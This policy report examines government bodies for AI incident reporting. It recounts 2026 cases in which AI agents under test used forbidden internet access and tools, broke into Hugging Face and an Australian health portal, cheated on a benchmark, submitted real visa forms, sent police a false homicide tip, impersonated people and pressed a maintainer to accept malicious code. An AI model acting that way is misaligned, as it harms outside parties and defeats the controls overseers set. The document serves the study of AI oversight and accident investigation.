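# Government bodies for detecting AI risks and accidents, and how they could share incident information across borders

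## What an AI incident office is and why governments are asked to create one

An AI incident office is a government body that receives reports of accidents and dangerous behaviour involving artificial intelligence, looks for unreported incidents, or investigates why incidents happened. Very few of these bodies use that name. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office does this work. California takes reports under a state law, and in October 2026 three US federal agencies concerned with technical standards and computer security opened voluntary reporting channels.

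The model comes from older industries such as aviation, where authorities collect accounts of crashes and close calls so that every airline can learn from them. For years, the case for doing the same with AI rested largely on scattered failures and forecasts. A series of incidents in 2026 strengthened it. AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, broke into a technology company's servers and an Australian government portal, filed visa applications with the US State Department and sent police a false tip about a murder. Most of these agents were being tested at the time, and the companies and laboratories running the tests often took weeks to notice what had happened.

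### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits set for it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing did both. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, but they entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and took some private data.

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had one in its own laboratory. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent under test in late July 2026 tried to get malicious code into a piece of open-source software, and used invented online identities to press the software's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer was suspicious and refused, so for everyone who uses that software this was a near miss.

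AISI is also right to class the whole episode as an incident, because agents had already acted on real people outside the test. It found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So the same event can be an incident for the laboratory and a near miss for the public.

A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to an incident, such as a newly found dangerous capability. OpenAI identified one when it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. As the run went on, agents that were supposed to work alone passed data to each other more and more often. This harmed nobody at the time, but in July the same behavior let agents pool their work in the break-in.

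*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) sets out a narrower term that US agencies use, *control incident*. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator put in place to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The event counts even if nobody outside the developer is harmed. It does not count if an attacker directed the agent, for instance by planting instructions in text that the agent would read. A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, and an ordinary cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system, so a single event can be both, as the Hugging Face incident was.

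Much of the press prefers to say that AI systems go "rogue". Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that the word treats software as a person and obscures other issues. An incident office can avoid the word. It needs to know what a system did and what limits it was under, and it can establish both without settling what the system wanted, if anything.

### Four jobs that are easily confused

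People who call for "an AI safety agency" may have any of four jobs in mind.

Governments can test AI models before release to learn what they could do. AISI does this in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does it in the United States. The tester chooses the model and the conditions, which makes the results informative but limits what they cover. For example, a test in London cannot show what a developer's own agents did last month on a server in California.

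To receive reports, an incident office needs an address that companies know about, staff who can tell a serious message from a trivial one, and a list of people to contact at any hour. When OpenAI wrote to tell Australia that an agent had got into a government health portal, the message went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and about a day and a half passed before anyone began to deal with it.

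An accident investigation reconstructs what happened and looks for the causes. A *no-blame investigation* leaves fault and punishment to others. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI investigated itself with advice from the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examined the models' behaviour separately, with OpenAI's consent. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research institute GovAI, says that investigations of this kind have produced concrete lessons, but that they are limited and voluntary and left important questions open.

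Another task is punishing breaches of the law. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has promised a regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties" on AI companies (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Existing criminal law is poorly suited to these events. Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the main US statute on computer intrusion requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, and there may be no such person when an agent acts uninstructed.

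The confusion matters because the jobs conflict. Hoefer observes that a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. People trying to prevent the next accident need this information, but so do prosecutors and plaintiffs. A company will disclose less if it expects the recipient of its report to fine it. The EU's AI Office is already in this position. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to it, and according to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

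### How the proposal developed

An early and influential version came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In *AI Accidents* (2021), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner sorted failures by cause. Some systems break down in unfamiliar conditions, some pursue a goal subtly different from the one their designers meant, and some fail because nobody can adequately monitor or control them in operation. They thought governments lacked a common base of knowledge about when and why AI fails, and recommended that governments work with private companies to share information about accidents and near misses.

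Three years later the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, used the general point to criticize a particular ministry. Tommy Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* (2024) noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, while the ministry responsible for AI policy had no central, up-to-date picture of incidents as they emerged. Individual regulators gathered reports in their own fields, such as medical devices. The ministry might learn from newspapers about incidents outside those fields: failures of the most capable general-purpose models, errors in the government's own use of AI to deliver public services, and the use of AI for disinformation or for work on biological weapons. Shaffer Shane asked the ministry to start with a reporting system for the government's own AI, find out from regulators where the worst gaps were, and build the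 capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database.

Both works focused mainly on systems already in use. By the time Zaheed Kara wrote the GovAI brief, published on 18 September 2026, the problems had shifted to models in training, in evaluation or in use only inside the company that built them. Customers don't use these models, so they can't report problems with them. GovAI was also more critical than the earlier works, because reporting laws existed by then. California officials had said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report. GovAI concluded that existing rules did not reliably reveal such incidents or ensure that anyone independent investigated them, and it proposed wider reporting duties and independent inquiries.

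### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing internally how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed.

From 10 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, but the intrusion did not improve their scores. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. Many agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but carried on because they had misjudged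 how OpenAI would mark it.

Hugging Face's security team was the first to detect the activity and stopped it, and the company announced the incident on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's network on 19 July. The next day, its staff connected this to the activity at Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public that its models were responsible. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate, but according to OpenAI's later timeline, the discovery came nine days after the agents began targeting Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

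Warning signs had appeared much earlier. Agents left the first note on the improvised message board on 12 May, and late that month a team inside OpenAI observed both the board and forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and testing resumed. The people who handled the outage did not know what the other team had seen. These events explain the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

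Hugging Face was the main victim, but OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services, and it promised to notify the owners. It reported no effect on its own customers' data.

### An OpenAI agent on Australian government health sites

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public material. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed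 govt portal* describes the portal as holding non-sensitive statistics such as spending data.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not recognise the intrusion. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had written it up by 12 August. The company waited until 10 September to email the agency's public inbox about a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff opened the message on 11 September, started checking it after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days after the email. Albanese made the matter public about two weeks after the email. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that he said no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

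In November Albanese's government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure "inadequate", though he described the effect on personal privacy as minor. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the agent had also reached three other systems. OpenAI apologised and conceded, in Fischer and Presta's summary, that it should have shared preliminary findings without waiting for its internal investigation to finish. That wait accounts for the four-week delay in August and September. The Australian government was responsible for the nine-day delay, during which the country's AI Safety Institute did not know about the incident because the only agency that had received the message was still working out what it was.

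### Anthropic's visa applications and police tip

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a group of unintended actions on 9 October 2026. Two of them involved forms.

In a form-filling test, a model was meant to complete a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. This happened 20 times, once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The applications were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government and that the department said its systems were never compromised. The public disclosure came about five months after the first application.

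The police tip came from a different test, in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. On 18 July it landed on a page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the form, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the website contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. It is therefore arguable whether the model broke a limit, but sending police a false statement is a harm under any definition.

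Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October by most accounts, or on 8 October by its own account. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department knew nothing about the tip until then. Officers then searched their records and found the message, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the delay "unacceptable".

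Other Claude models had run commands on a university's server, used access tokens to query a local government's map server, and taken data from a state agency without paying its fee. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", briefed the White House and notified each agency. It also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

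### Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI and other cases

In October 2026 AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and impersonated members of its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events, all involving a company called Trajectory Labs and an alignment evaluation by a third party, that is, an outside test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The agents reached no private data. Here the target itself published the incident report. The case also extends the list of organisations an incident office has to think about, since the agents' activity came out of an evaluation firm's work and not out of a frontier developer's own laboratory. (A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.)

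Several incidents involved another outside tester, Irregular. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had compromised three real organisations during tests. A "misunderstanding" with Irregular had left the test machines open to the internet, while the models were told they had no access. The Record reports that in one case a model published a malicious software package, which then ran on 15 real systems. OpenAI and Meta each acknowledged an incident connected with Irregular. Google's Gemini entered the websites of three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google disclosed this nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google said the model had stopped each time.

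OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at one point posing as its administrator. This became public in early September. OpenAI had stayed silent about it for weeks, according to Collins (*OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, 2026), or for many months, according to Moody. Later that month, the company said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). Outside researchers then used public web archives to identify two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one against a US Department of Education site and one against Canada's national archives, along with aggressive probing of many other government sites (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026).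 They found no case in which agents had obtained anything that was not already public.

### How the public found out

No one first learned of these incidents from a mandatory report. Hugging Face and Epoch AI, the injured parties, disclosed what had happened to them, and AISI disclosed its own accident. Anthropic volunteered what it had found, OpenAI told the Australian government, which later told the public, and Google responded to a newspaper. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but the public already knew about it.

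Speed varied enormously, as the four cases with firm dates show.

| Event (2026) | Agents acted | Operator noticed | Operator told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publishing its report |
| Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October |

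AISI ended its test within an hour of the first alert. In the two slow cases, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew of the incident. For the Medicare portal, this took up to 54 days, and another 29 days passed between the write-up and the email. For the police tip, it took 72 days, followed by a further nine or ten. Critics have concentrated on the delay after discovery, for which a company can most easily be blamed. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would shorten only this later delay.

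The known incidents did little damage, and the companies owned up, published timelines and, in OpenAI's case, let outsiders study what had gone wrong. A sceptic could cite this record to question the need for a new government body. But the record includes only incidents that somebody disclosed or stumbled upon, so it cannot show how often companies stay silent. The victims were not a reliable check either. Philadelphia's police had the false tip in their records for more than two months and took it for spam.

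Voluntary disclosure also lets the company choose which questions to answer. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and one of the researchers behind the findings on government websites, called Anthropic's October disclosure encouraging and said it underlined the need for independent verification. On 10 August, members of Congress had asked Anthropic about the incidents at Irregular. They asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, and Representative Casar's office asked it again in a follow-up letter.

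## Choosing the office's mandate, powers and place in government

Anthropic could leave Congress's question about the network logs unanswered because a letter from a representative does not oblige a company to reply. An incident office that can only write letters will have the same problem. An office's founding law determines what it can demand from companies. Its place in government also matters, because a company will talk differently to an official who can fine it than to a researcher or an intelligence officer.

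A government can assign this work to a desk inside a regulator, a technical institute with no power to punish, a security or intelligence agency, or an independent accident board. The initial choice may be hard to undo. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites the early internet as a case where early governance decisions had lasting effects.

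### A desk inside a regulator

The European Union gave the job to a regulator, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the office. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from those companies, evaluate their models, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them. The AI Office could therefore investigate the Hugging Face break-in without relying on OpenAI to cooperate voluntarily.

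However, the same powers may make companies less candid. We can't tell from one case whether companies will respond with fuller reports or fewer. A regulator also has trouble investigating accidents that its own weak rules or missed warnings helped cause, because its investigators would be writing about their colleagues. The AI Office must also promote AI development in Europe, and a harsh accident report could conflict with that goal.

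California chose its Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, to receive AI incident reports. The office is a regulator only in a loose sense, because the state's attorney general goes to court for penalties. As an emergency agency, it has duty officers at all hours, whereas OpenAI's email to Australia did not reach anyone on duty. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, so it should learn of some hazards before anything goes wrong. However, it lacks long experience with AI and can do little about events outside the law's definition, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

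New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and places a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners are used to reading confidential records at reluctant companies. That experience may be more useful than prior knowledge of AI, because an office can hire AI experts.

The federal government might challenge both states' AI laws. In December 2025 an executive order set up a process for identifying state AI policies to potentially challenge, and linked it to federal grants. The following month the Department of Justice created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. If an office exists only under state law, a court could strike down companies' duty to report to it, so they have some reason to wait before investing much in compliance.

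### A technical institute without enforcement powers

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the government's science and technology department and has no statute of its own. Companies let it test their models by agreement, and they have agreed fairly often. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a comparative study from a China-based international organisation. Staff who have tested that many models can judge whether a behaviour reported by one company has already appeared in other companies' models. A developer also risks less by being frank with the institute than with a regulator.

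But an institute of this kind sees only what companies choose to show it. It cannot require developers to preserve their logs or let staff speak, and developers can stop answering its questions. Governments may also forget it, as Australia's did with its AI Safety Institute after the Medicare intrusion.

A testing institute can also cause accidents, as AISI did in July. AISI investigated itself. There is no sign that it held anything back, but a government that makes its testing laboratory the main investigator of AI accidents should name someone else to investigate the laboratory's own.

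The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and frontier developers directly. It separately asks Congress to legislate on incident reporting. The two requests belong together because more funding could help the centre analyse reports but would not oblige anyone to send them.

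### A security or intelligence agency

Some hazards cannot go into a public report while they remain dangerous. A White House meeting on 3 December 2026 discussed one example, AI companies' recent discoveries that bear on the security of cryptography. The officials and companies present repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An office that receives such news needs staff with security clearances, secure communications and a way to warn the owners of vulnerable systems quietly. Security agencies already have all three. They can also collect information about foreign developers that will never file a report, and IFP wants American intelligence agencies to do more of this.

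But secrecy spreads to matters that do not need it. An executive order of June 2026 directed a small group of national security bodies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Models above a classified threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government asks participating developers for access to them for up to 30 days before release. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, notes that the order does not publicly define the term. This may be tolerable for pre-release testing, because the government can tell the developer privately that its model qualifies. A secret test for which incidents must be reported would work much worse, because journalists, injured companies and employees could not tell when a developer had failed to report. Much of what is known about the events of 2026 came from people outside the developer.

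Warnings also have to reach people without clearances. The events involving Irregular and Trajectory Labs began in the work of small evaluation firms, and other such firms need to know which mistakes to avoid. Security agencies can also use a model that is good at breaking into computers, so they may be tempted to keep a weakness secret when the owner of the affected system needs to know about it. Foreign governments know this, and China's agencies in particular would hesitate to send a warning to an American intelligence service.

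### An independent accident board

People who want an independent AI investigator usually have in mind the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation and separated it from the department in 1974. Most of the figures here come from the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

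The collision over Washington in January 2025 between an Army helicopter and an airliner shows the reason for the separation. Controllers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were handling both aircraft, and the FAA belongs to the Department of Transportation, so investigators employed by the department would have had to judge their own employer. The 1974 act also lets the board evaluate how well government agencies look after transport safety, so it can criticise the FAA's rules as well as an airline's repairs.

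The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. By statute, they serve five-year terms, no more than three may come from one party, and the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This protection is weaker in practice. President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, well before his term ended.

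US federal law lets the National Transportation Safety Board summon witnesses, put them under oath and subpoena documents, and it can ask a court to enforce the subpoenas. Its investigators may enter the property where an accident happened and inspect related records, processes and facilities. The board's investigation takes priority over other federal agencies' investigations. But if the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs that an intentional crime caused the accident, the FBI takes priority. An AI office would need a similar rule from the start, because a break-in by an AI agent can look identical to one by a criminal for the first week.

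The board also relies on the companies it investigates. The manufacturer and the airline lend engineers, since nobody else knows the aircraft as well, and the board keeps lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. An AI board would depend on developers even more, because a frontier model normally runs only on computers that its developer controls, whereas investigators can take a damaged engine to a laboratory. The law would have to let investigators run the model involved in an incident, with the same tools and instructions, and require the developer to keep that version until they have finished.

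*Recommendations.* The NTSB cannot regulate anyone or start enforcement action. Instead it issues safety recommendations. By September 2025 it had issued 15,682, or about 270 a year since 1967, to more than 2,500 recipients. The secretary of transportation must answer those addressed to the department in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Airlines and manufacturers have no such duty. The NTSB attributes its influence to a reputation for objectivity and thoroughness, and traces many safety features of aircraft, cars, trains and ships to its recommendations. However, an agency asking for money has reason to stress this, and the number of recommendations issued does not show how many made a difference. One advantage of lacking binding power is that the board can recommend an expensive change without first proving in a legal proceeding that the benefits exceed the costs.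 A regulator that decides not to act then has to explain why in public.

No part of the board's accident report may be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages from that accident. Investigators may testify about the facts they found, but not about their opinion of the cause. Bereaved families can still sue the airline over the same facts, but they must prove the cause themselves. This gives companies one less reason to dispute the report's wording with investigators. The protection is narrower than relief from liability for companies that report incidents, which concerns what happens before an investigation starts.

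The board's one role connected with punishment is hearing appeals from pilots and mariners against penalties and licence decisions by the FAA and the Coast Guard. It cannot begin such a case. A new AI office has no obvious reason to copy this arrangement.

*Size.* The board had 416 staff on 30 September 2025, down from 445 in the 2024 fiscal year, after departures and a federal hiring freeze. They respond to more than 1,300 new accidents and incidents in the United States each year and assist with about 450 abroad. The regular budget request for 2027 is $145 million, or about $83,000 per event. The cost varies widely, since most events involve light aircraft, but a single airliner crash can occupy a large team for a year or more.

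The AI incidents publicly known from 2026 are a tiny caseload by comparison. A few dozen investigators could probably have handled them, if the government could compete with frontier developers to hire them. But the known incidents are the wrong basis for planning, because others may not have been found yet. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only by going back through its records, and nobody knows what similar searches elsewhere would find.

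The board's mandate suggests a way to manage that uncertainty. It must investigate every civil aviation accident but only selected highway crashes, and it may also take up accidents that are catastrophic or point to a recurring problem. A similar mandate could require an AI board to investigate every case in which a frontier developer's agent enters an outsider's systems, and let it choose which other incidents to investigate.

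There are two reasonable objections to copying the NTSB. The first is that a full investigation often takes more than a year, and by then a developer may have replaced the model twice. Interim findings would help, and the most important causes, such as a badly isolated test network or two teams that do not talk to each other, outlast any one model. The second is that the NTSB works well partly because the FAA can act on its advice. In a country with no AI regulator, an accident board would send most of its recommendations to companies that can ignore them.

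### The US arrangement in December 2026

The United States has an improvised mixture of these models. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies and an executive order on "super intelligence". The order required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

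The accord is one page long and carries no penalties, but Trump has called it "morally binding". *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, that Musk's company SpaceX is now among the parties, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but declined to sign.

He announced the body meant to follow it up on 4 October, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* records. Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Force:

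- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members of the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. As Stan points out, it has no statutory authority or budget. It therefore cannot compel a company to hand over a document, although some of its members can in their other jobs.

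The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period would end around 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other areas with both civilian and military uses, and on "model control and accountability". Most of what went wrong in 2026 falls under the last topic. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

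According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael will build the reporting system, and Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. The reporting system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The article also quotes the leaders' warning to companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The leaders' first case was Anthropic's visa applications.

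On 3 December the force met the six companies and agreed dates for the accord's commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The controls should ensure that models do not enter "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House's words, and should monitor models in certain "critical areas". The parties have not fully defined those areas, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

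The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. None of the five commitments requires telling the government about an incident. External auditors could become a valuable second source of reports, but only if they are required to pass on what they find.

On paper, the American system is closest to the security-agency model, since an intelligence chief chairs it and a Pentagon official is building the intake system. But it also has the main weakness of the regulator model. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an outside research organisation that helped examine the Hugging Face incident, over agents that escaped their test environments. A company lawyer deciding how much to tell the force has to assume that the official leading that investigation may read the report.

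Developers also have too many places to report incidents. A developer in San Francisco with a serious incident might consider reporting to the three federal agencies that opened voluntary channels in October, Michael's system once it exists, California's emergency office, New York's new office and the EU's AI Office. IFP wants the White House to give each federal agency a clear role. Until that happens, a report can easily reach someone who does not know what to do with it, as happened in Australia.

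Of the bodies described so far, only the NTSB can compel evidence without also being able to punish the company that supplies it.

| Body | Can it compel evidence? | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, using the Commission's powers | Yes, through Commission fines |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Only the reports that the law requires | No; the attorney general can sue |
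| UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
| US centre at NIST | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | No, but one leader chairs the FTC |
| NTSB | Yes | No |

### Whether a new body is needed

A sceptic can accept everything above and still doubt that AI needs its own investigator. The best factual support for that doubt comes from *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026), an article in the legal publication *Lawfare*. Thallam argues that the recent failures at frontier developers came from faulty test environments, not from models outwitting the people overseeing them, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. If so, the remedy might be to make developers follow those standards and leave incidents to the agencies that already deal with break-ins.

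Much of the record fits the diagnosis. A properly isolated network would have stopped both the intrusions from Irregular's test machines and Anthropic's visa applications, regardless of how the models tended to behave.

The conclusion about institutions does not follow as easily, and Thallam does not insist on it, writing in the same article that Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime. Many aircraft accidents also involve someone departing from a familiar procedure, and the NTSB still investigates them to find out why competent people did so. At OpenAI, an inquiry found that the teams that saw the early warning signs had not shared what they knew with each other, which a security standard would not have revealed.

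Knowing about one failure also did not reliably prevent the next. Anthropic's models sent nearly all of their visa applications after the company had disclosed the incidents at Irregular. The two tests differed, and a lesson about an outside contractor's network may not automatically carry over to an internal form-filling exercise. That is a reason for someone to check whether a company has learned the wider lesson, but no US agency had that duty.

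An agency that knows only computer security would miss part of this accident. OpenAI's agents got out through the open network, but what they did next, including pooling their work, depended on how OpenAI had trained them. An auditor checking firewalls would have had no reason to look for the growing exchange of data between the agents during training.

Existing agencies may be enough for part of the work. Bommasani and colleagues argue that reporting on AI's harms may not require any AI-specific regulatory authority, because existing regulators could act on many of the risks that reports reveal. They suggest reviewing existing powers first, then legislating to fill the gaps. Their argument applies mainly to AI systems already in use, where a medical regulator can deal with a faulty diagnostic tool and a financial regulator with a faulty lending model. It is less convincing for a model that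 goes wrong inside its developer's laboratory, which no sectoral regulator supervises.

The dispute is easier to resolve if one body receives reports and another investigates accidents. A cybersecurity or emergency agency that is already staffed overnight can receive reports within weeks of a decision, and building a second one would be wasteful. The case for a separate body is strongest for investigation, since the investigator may have to criticise the regulator, the testing institute or the developer, and should not depend on any of them. A government that cannot pass a law this year could start the investigators inside an existing department and promise to separate them later. The NTSB spent seven years inside such a department. The risk is that the department comes to prefer this arrangement and the promise is not kept.

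### How countries compare on incident reporting

Most governments are not yet far enough along for the choice of an office's mandate, powers and place in government to matter. A November 2026 World Internet Conference study, led by researchers at Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge, examined 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI risks. Its grades run from S and A, which mean relatively stable arrangements, down to D. Only about six of the countries, or a quarter, reached S or A for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

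| What the study graded | Share of 24 countries graded S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring signals of risk | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Incident response and review afterwards | Around 40% |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Incident reporting and near-miss sharing | About a quarter |

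Many governments have arrangements for watching AI risk (second row) but no settled way for companies to report accidents to them (last row), so they are probably watching published research and the news. The 13 high-income countries among the 24 were better prepared overall, though the researchers found that income did not fully explain the differences between countries.

The grades deserve some caution. They are based on public information, so a country can earn a good one for a reporting scheme that has yet to produce a useful report. California's law would do fairly well on such a test even though it missed the best-known incident of the year. The data stop at 31 August 2026, before the new federal channels and the Super Intelligence Force existed, and the study leaves out military AI. The results are also not meant as a ranking.

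### Powers to write into the founding law

Companies can voluntarily grant the office many of the powers below for a while, as OpenAI did for the outsiders who examined its models. But the office needs those powers in law in case a company refuses. If a government has one agency receive incident reports and another investigate them, the investigator needs nearly all of these powers.

1. Receive reports from developers, evaluation firms, research institutes, injured parties and individual employees, including reports about models that no customer has ever used. The law must also set the reporting threshold and the deadline.
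2. Order a company to preserve logs, agent messages and the exact version of the model involved. A routine repair can destroy evidence, as it did with the message board at OpenAI.
3. Demand documents and testimony, enter premises, and ask a court to enforce the demand.
4. Run the model involved, on the developer's computers if necessary, with the tools and instructions it had at the time.
5. Open an investigation without waiting for a report, including into near misses and into minor events that keep recurring.
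6. Examine government bodies, among them the AI regulator, the state's own testing laboratory and any agency that mishandled a warning.
7. Take priority over other civil inquiries, and hand the lead to the police when there are signs of a deliberate crime.
8. Warn those at risk immediately, before the cause is certain, and pass warnings to other agencies and to foreign counterparts.
9. Publish findings without the consent of the company or a minister, leaving out only details that would help someone repeat the harm.
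10. Require a written answer to each recommendation within a fixed time, with reasons for any refusal. The NTSB can expect this from the transport secretary but not from companies, and an AI office should have it for both.
11. Keep its analysis out of suits for damages while leaving the underlying facts open to the courts, and keep what companies tell it in confidence away from officials who bring penalties. Any further relief for companies that report needs its own clause.
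12. Spend a budget of its own, pay salaries that can attract people from frontier developers, obtain security clearances for them, and bar them from investigating a recent employer. Its leaders need fixed terms.

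## Deciding which events must be reported, and how fast

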